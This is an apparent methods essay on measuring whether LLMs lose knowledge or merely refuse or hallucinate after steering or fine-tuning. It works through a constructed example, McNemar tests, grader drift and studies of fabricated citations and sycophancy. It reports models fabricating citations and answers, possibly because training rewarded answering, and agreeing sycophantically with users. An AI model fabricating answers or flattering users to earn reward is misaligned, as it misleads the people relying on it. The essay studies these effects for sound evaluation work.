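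Che and Li confirmed the strong effect using six response categories that do not count broken output or hedged answers as abstention, which matters when the push is so large. When they set the feature to values it takes on ordinary questions, abstention barely changed. It increased only beyond that range. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate refusal direction, so the test was not simply too weak. Strong steering towards abstention is therefore poor evidence that the model has become better at recognising unknown entities.

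### When refusal falls instead

Unsupported answers can also increase without any loss of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues found a second feature that responds to familiar entities. According to Che and Li, steering with this feature made the model invent details about a nonexistent player that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Steering did not change the model's parameters, so the model cannot have lost the knowledge it needed to decline.

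Training can have a similar effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports a case in which reinforcement fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate on unanswerable problems from 0.30 to 0.08. If training rewards correct answers and gives nothing for declining, a model can learn to attempt every problem, even those it can still identify as unsolvable. But training also changes the parameters, so the model may have lost knowledge. To check, an evaluator can compare accuracy on answerable questions before and after training, then ask both versions of the model which problems are defective. If the trained model can still distinguish defective problems from sound ones, it has kept that ability but stopped using it unprompted.

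## What does the effect left after adjustment show?

In the constructed example, two drops remain unexplained after the adjustments. The after model's rate of unsupported answers is 17.9 points lower than generic refusal predicts. Even when both models have to answer, the after model gives 690 correct answers out of 1,000, 2 points lower than the before model's 710.

These falls may have different causes, because a model's ability to answer and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can change separately. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, training for accuracy consistently improved the answers but sometimes made models worse at recognizing wrong ones. The evaluator should therefore consider the two falls together but explain each separately.

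| Residual fall in unsupported answers | Correct answers under forced answering | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Steady | The model has become more selective and still knows its answers. |
| Yes | Fall | The model may assert less because it recalls less, though it may also have become more selective. |
| No | Steady | Generic refusal can explain the fall in unsupported answers, and the missing correct answers are withheld. |
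| No | Fall | The model refuses more and may have lost answers, with no sign that it recognises unanswerable questions better. |

The constructed example has both falls, but they differ greatly in size. The net loss under forced answering is 20 of 710 correct answers, or 2.8%. If weaker recall had also removed 2.8% of the before model's 300 unsupported answers, it would account for about 8 of the roughly 89 answers in the residual effect. Even the gross loss of 53 correct answers (7.5%) would account for only about 22. Weaker recall therefore explains at most a quarter of the residual effect, provided that unsupported answers depend on recall about as much as correct ones do.

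That assumption could be wrong, since the model may have lost more of the facts behind the unanswerable questions than of the facts in the answerable set. The evaluator can test this by asking directly about the facts behind the unanswerable questions. If the after model no longer invents a year for Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize but still knows that she won in 1903 and 1911, weaker recall is not the reason. If it has forgotten both years, weaker recall is a plausible explanation.

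The residual effect depends more on the choice of comparison questions than on sampling error. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 14 to 22 points around the estimate of 17.9. Estimating generic refusal from questions the model had previously answered wrong, instead of those it had answered correctly, removed the residual effect.

### Can chance explain the lost answers?

The 2-point fall under forced answering is small enough that it may well be due to chance. In the constructed example, the after model failed on 53 questions that the before model got right and succeeded on 33 that the before model got wrong. In the normal run, the after model answered 20 of the 53 wrongly and refused another 32, which it did not answer correctly when forced. The before model had answered the remaining question correctly only under forced answering.

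McNemar's test uses only the 86 questions on which the models differ. If the differences were pure noise, each of those questions would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The test statistic is

*z* = (53 − 33) / √(53 + 33) ≈ 2.16

which gives *p* ≈ 0.03. Noise alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference, which here gives *z* ≈ 2.05 and *p* ≈ 0.04.

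The test is sensitive because both models answer the same questions, which controls for the difficulty of each item, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains. If we treated 710 and 690 as coming from two separate samples of 1,000 questions, *p* would be about 0.33, and we would probably dismiss the fall. Even with pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the net fall runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points, so its size is very uncertain.

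The test shows that losses outnumber gains by more than chance would usually produce, so pure noise is unlikely. It doesn't show that the intervention erased any knowledge, because a grader that treated the two models differently or a leftover habit of refusing could also cause this result.

The test also requires that the evaluator did not choose the questions because the model had answered them correctly before the change. Dahal and colleagues chose their questions that way, which is reasonable for testing unlearning. But if the evaluator uses the same run to choose the questions and set the baseline, a later run can only lose correct answers, so even an unchanged model would appear to forget when rerun.

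### How many answers would change anyway?

McNemar's test compares losses with gains but doesn't show how many of the 53 losses would have occurred without the intervention. To find out, the evaluator has to run the pre-intervention model again with the same normal and forced prompts and compare the two runs.

Suppose the model from before the intervention loses 31 correct answers and gains 30 when rerun. The intervention then accounts for about 22 of the 53 losses, and the rest are ordinary variation between runs. If the rerun instead loses 4 and gains 5, the intervention accounts for about 49 losses and 28 gains, so it changed far more of what the model answers correctly. The net fall in correct answers and the *p*-value are the same in both cases. One rerun is also subject to chance, so several are better.

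*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) shows how large this turnover can be. The study used questions from a test of social bias that describe two people without giving enough information to choose between them, so "unknown" is the right answer. When Rath reran small models with a different random seed, from less than 1% to 27% of a model's refusals became stereotyped answers, with 14.5% for SmolLM2-1.7B. After SmolLM2 was trained on a larger model's responses, about 12% to 16% of its original refusals became stereotyped answers, which would have looked like damage from training without the rerun for comparison.

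Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, reduces turnover but doesn't eliminate it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to give identical results. *M-GATE* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that random variation in a word's probability was significant when that probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible when it was near 0 or 1.

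The evaluator can therefore check which answers disappeared. If the before model answers most of the 53 lost questions correctly only some of the time, turnover may explain many of the losses. Losses on questions it answers correctly on every try need another explanation.

If the intervention is training, the training run adds variation. Rath found that two models trained in the same way with different seeds could differ from each other as much as trained models differed from the original. To tell whether an effect came from learning from a larger model or from training in general, Rath also trained control models on the same prompts with human-written answers. The equivalent control for refusal training is the ordinary fine-tuning that Zhu and colleagues used, ideally repeated with several seeds.

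### Other explanations for the two falls

Each of the following problems could create or hide one of the falls, and each has a check that would expose it.

| Explanation | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Losses and gains appear without any real change. | Rerun the before model and apply the paired test. |
| Coding errors | Either fall appears or disappears because the coder treats the models differently. | Recode the same responses blind. |
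| Hedges counted as answers | A more cautious model seems unchanged, or a hedged lucky guess hides a loss of knowledge. | Code hedged answers separately and calculate both results with and without them. |
| Surviving refusal habit | Known answers stay missing from the forced run. | Count remaining refusals and remove any option to decline. |
| Damaged answer format | The grader misses correct answers or invents wrong ones. | Read the unscored responses and regrade them by hand. |

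Small grading errors could explain the fall under forced answering. If the grader missed 3% more of the after model's correct answers than of the before model's, that alone would produce a fall of about 20 correct answers. Only 86 questions changed outcome, so two people can read all of them without knowing which model wrote which response. They should also read a sample of the other questions, where the grader may have hidden a loss by marking a wrong answer correct.

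A model used as a judge can also change during a study. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a model with web search to check citations that other models had written. Partway through, the share it judged to be fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, although the mix of citations hardly changed. If Naboulsi had judged one group of models before that point and another after it, the drift would have looked like a difference between the groups. Naboulsi had the judge reassess 500 of the citations with identical prompts. About one verdict in six changed, and the rate of change did not differ detectably between the conditions under comparison. However, with only about 62 citations per condition in each period, this check could have missed a moderate difference.

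How hedges are counted can change the result much more. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count "I am not sure but maybe …" as expressed uncertainty, while the coding used in the constructed example counts it as an answer if a name follows. They took questions that two models had answered wrongly and asked the same models again in about ten wordings. In 36% of cases, the model stayed wrong in every wording and never expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Their rule exaggerates the change somewhat, because a single uncertain response was enough to count a question the model never got right as expressed uncertainty. Still, an evaluator who invited only the after model to express uncertainty could create a large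 apparent improvement.

Rath also tested refusal by training SmolLM2-1.7B in several ways and giving each version answerable four-option science questions, with and without a fifth option, "Cannot be determined".

| Training | Correct without fifth option (%) | Unreadable without fifth option (%) | Correct with fifth option (%) | Chose fifth option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 0.0 | 73 | 14.0 |
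| Refusal examples as 7% of the data | 75 | 0.8 | 4 | 95.4 |
| Matched refusal and answer examples, with a larger model's responses | 34 | 0.0 | 1 | 98.6 |
| A larger model's responses only (Gemma-2-9B) | 64 | 16.6 | 48 | 30.0 |

When a fifth option let them decline, both models trained on refusal examples answered almost nothing correctly. Without that option, the model trained on 7% refusal examples did about as well as the original, so it had been declining questions it could answer. The model trained on matched examples was still right only 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. All of its responses were readable, so neither the refusal option nor a damaged format explains its loss of ability.

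Format may explain the result in the last row. If the unreadable responses were counted as wrong, the model was right on about 77% of the readable ones, almost the same share as the original model. The questions with readable responses may have been easier, so the evaluator would need to read the other responses to be sure. A careless parser would add more errors. According to Rath, a common rule that takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the output would have affected up to 91% of the answers from some models, nearly always by recording an A.

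In the constructed example, a remaining habit of refusing can't explain why the after model answered 20 questions wrongly when it was free to decline. The habit could explain some of the results on the 32 questions that the model first refused, so those are the ones to test with other formats.

### Answers that come back

An answer that still seems lost after all these checks may be in the model but out of reach. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then only on new ones. In one version of the experiment, the model's recall of one old set collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new biographies continued, although the old facts never reappeared in the training data. Recall later declined again, more slowly.

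Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moved the model's representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift kept the model from recalling the facts but mostly preserved the differences between their representations. When the researchers subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. The slower decline came from changes to the representations of individual facts, which built up over time. An evaluator who tested the model only when recall was lowest would have concluded that training had erased the old facts. Testing several saved versions from the training run guards against this mistake, though facts the model never recalls again could still be stored.

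Brief retraining tests more directly whether a model has lost knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half, where accuracy should recover only if the model had kept the knowledge. They concluded that the drop did not reflect a loss of knowledge.

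In the constructed example, the evaluator could retrain the after model on half of the questions that the before model answered correctly and test it on the other half. Only about 27 of the 53 lost answers would be in the test half, so the result would be imprecise. The evaluator should also retrain the before model in the same way, since practice with the question format may improve any model's score.

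Rewording the questions takes less work, and it often recovers correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' test, the models gave a correct answer in at least one wording or setting for 62% of the questions they first got wrong. This standard is generous because the models answered the typical recovered question correctly in only about 13% to 17% of wordings, and some of those answers may have been lucky. About ten wordings were enough for fairly stable results. As Kim and colleagues point out, trying more wordings can only reduce the number of answers that seem inaccessible, so any count of inaccessible answers is an upper limit.

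An evaluator can't reliably tell from a model's certainty which answers the model has lost. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with questions that models repeatedly answered correctly, which showed that the models knew the answers. They then put a short, irrelevant passage before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The models got some of the questions wrong, and in 10% to 40% of those errors, their certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

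These errors also tended to recur. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, Llama's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA under two different passages overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. So a model that loses a correct answer and stays wrong under a second prompt may still have the fact. The models date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the rates may differ in current models. Even so, a confident wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has lost a fact.

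### When steering makes a model deny facts

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used a steering vector to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. The vector was the model's average activation when it disagreed with a user minus its average activation when it agreed. Buchan then presented both sides of each topic in separate conversations, such as "the Earth is flat" in one and "the Earth is round" in another.

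Steering sharply reduced agreement on matters of taste, where the model had previously agreed with both sides. But it also reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 20%. Testing only false statements would not have shown this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. Among items with similar starting rates of agreement, steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 88.9% and factual agreement by 14.3%, so the effect was far from uniform.

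Buchan suggests that the 20% fall may come from what the paper calls refusal leakage rather than a simple loss of knowledge. If the steering vector overlaps with the direction that produces refusals, adding it may partly trigger a refusal. Buchan leaves testing this to future work. A simpler possibility is that the vector just pushes the model towards "no", because it came from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

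The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. At half the main steering strength, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% when the prompt asked for a friend's casual opinion. With a neutral prompt, it fell from 100% to 70%. The model's parameters were identical in both cases, so the model cannot have forgotten more with the neutral prompt. However, this comparison doesn't distinguish refusal leakage from a general push towards disagreement.

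An evaluator could test refusal leakage by removing the part of the vector that overlaps with the refusal direction and steering again with what remains. If agreement with facts recovered while sycophancy stayed low, leakage would be the better explanation. Asking an open question such as "What shape is the Earth?" would also help, because a push towards "no" should matter less when the question doesn't call for a yes or no. The results come from one model, and steering had too little effect on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for a useful comparison.

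### Obscure questions as a third set

A model may give an unsupported answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because training rewarded it for answering anyway. Naboulsi tried to separate these two causes in a preregistered study, fixing the predictions and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered well-known works, obscure but real works, and works that do not exist. Models probably could not recall the obscure works, but an honest model might still treat them differently from invented ones. If inability alone caused fabrication, models should behave similarly on both.

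The study compared models at four stages, from the base model, trained only to predict text, to the finished assistant. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise faster on these questions than on well-known ones, as an incentive to fabricate might suggest. The study did not detect this difference with the original 12 models, but it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, but the study still did not detect the difference, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

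The design may also not fully separate the two causes. A model that can't recall an obscure court case may be unable to tell it from an invented one, so it could treat both alike even if training had rewarded fabrication. The base models' low fabrication rate also partly reflects how seldom they gave citations. The three original base models cited something in 5% to 21% of their responses, and their finished versions did so in 76% to 84%. Naboulsi counted a response without citations as free of fabrication, so much of the rise in fabrication could come from models attempting more citations.

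In another experiment, Naboulsi changed only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the trained models' estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%, although their knowledge was the same under both prompts. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect, so length was not the main cause. But the models may have fabricated citations simply because they followed the instruction to provide some. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether reward is the cause.

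Questions about obscure real subjects still help interpret a residual effect, because they resemble questions about invented subjects but have answers. In the constructed example, the evaluator could add real novels that few people have read and force both models to name each author. If the after model declines only the novels whose authors it can't name, its refusals match the gaps in its knowledge. If it also declines many whose authors it names correctly when forced, it is refusing unfamiliar-looking titles in general, which a comparison based on well-known novels would have missed.
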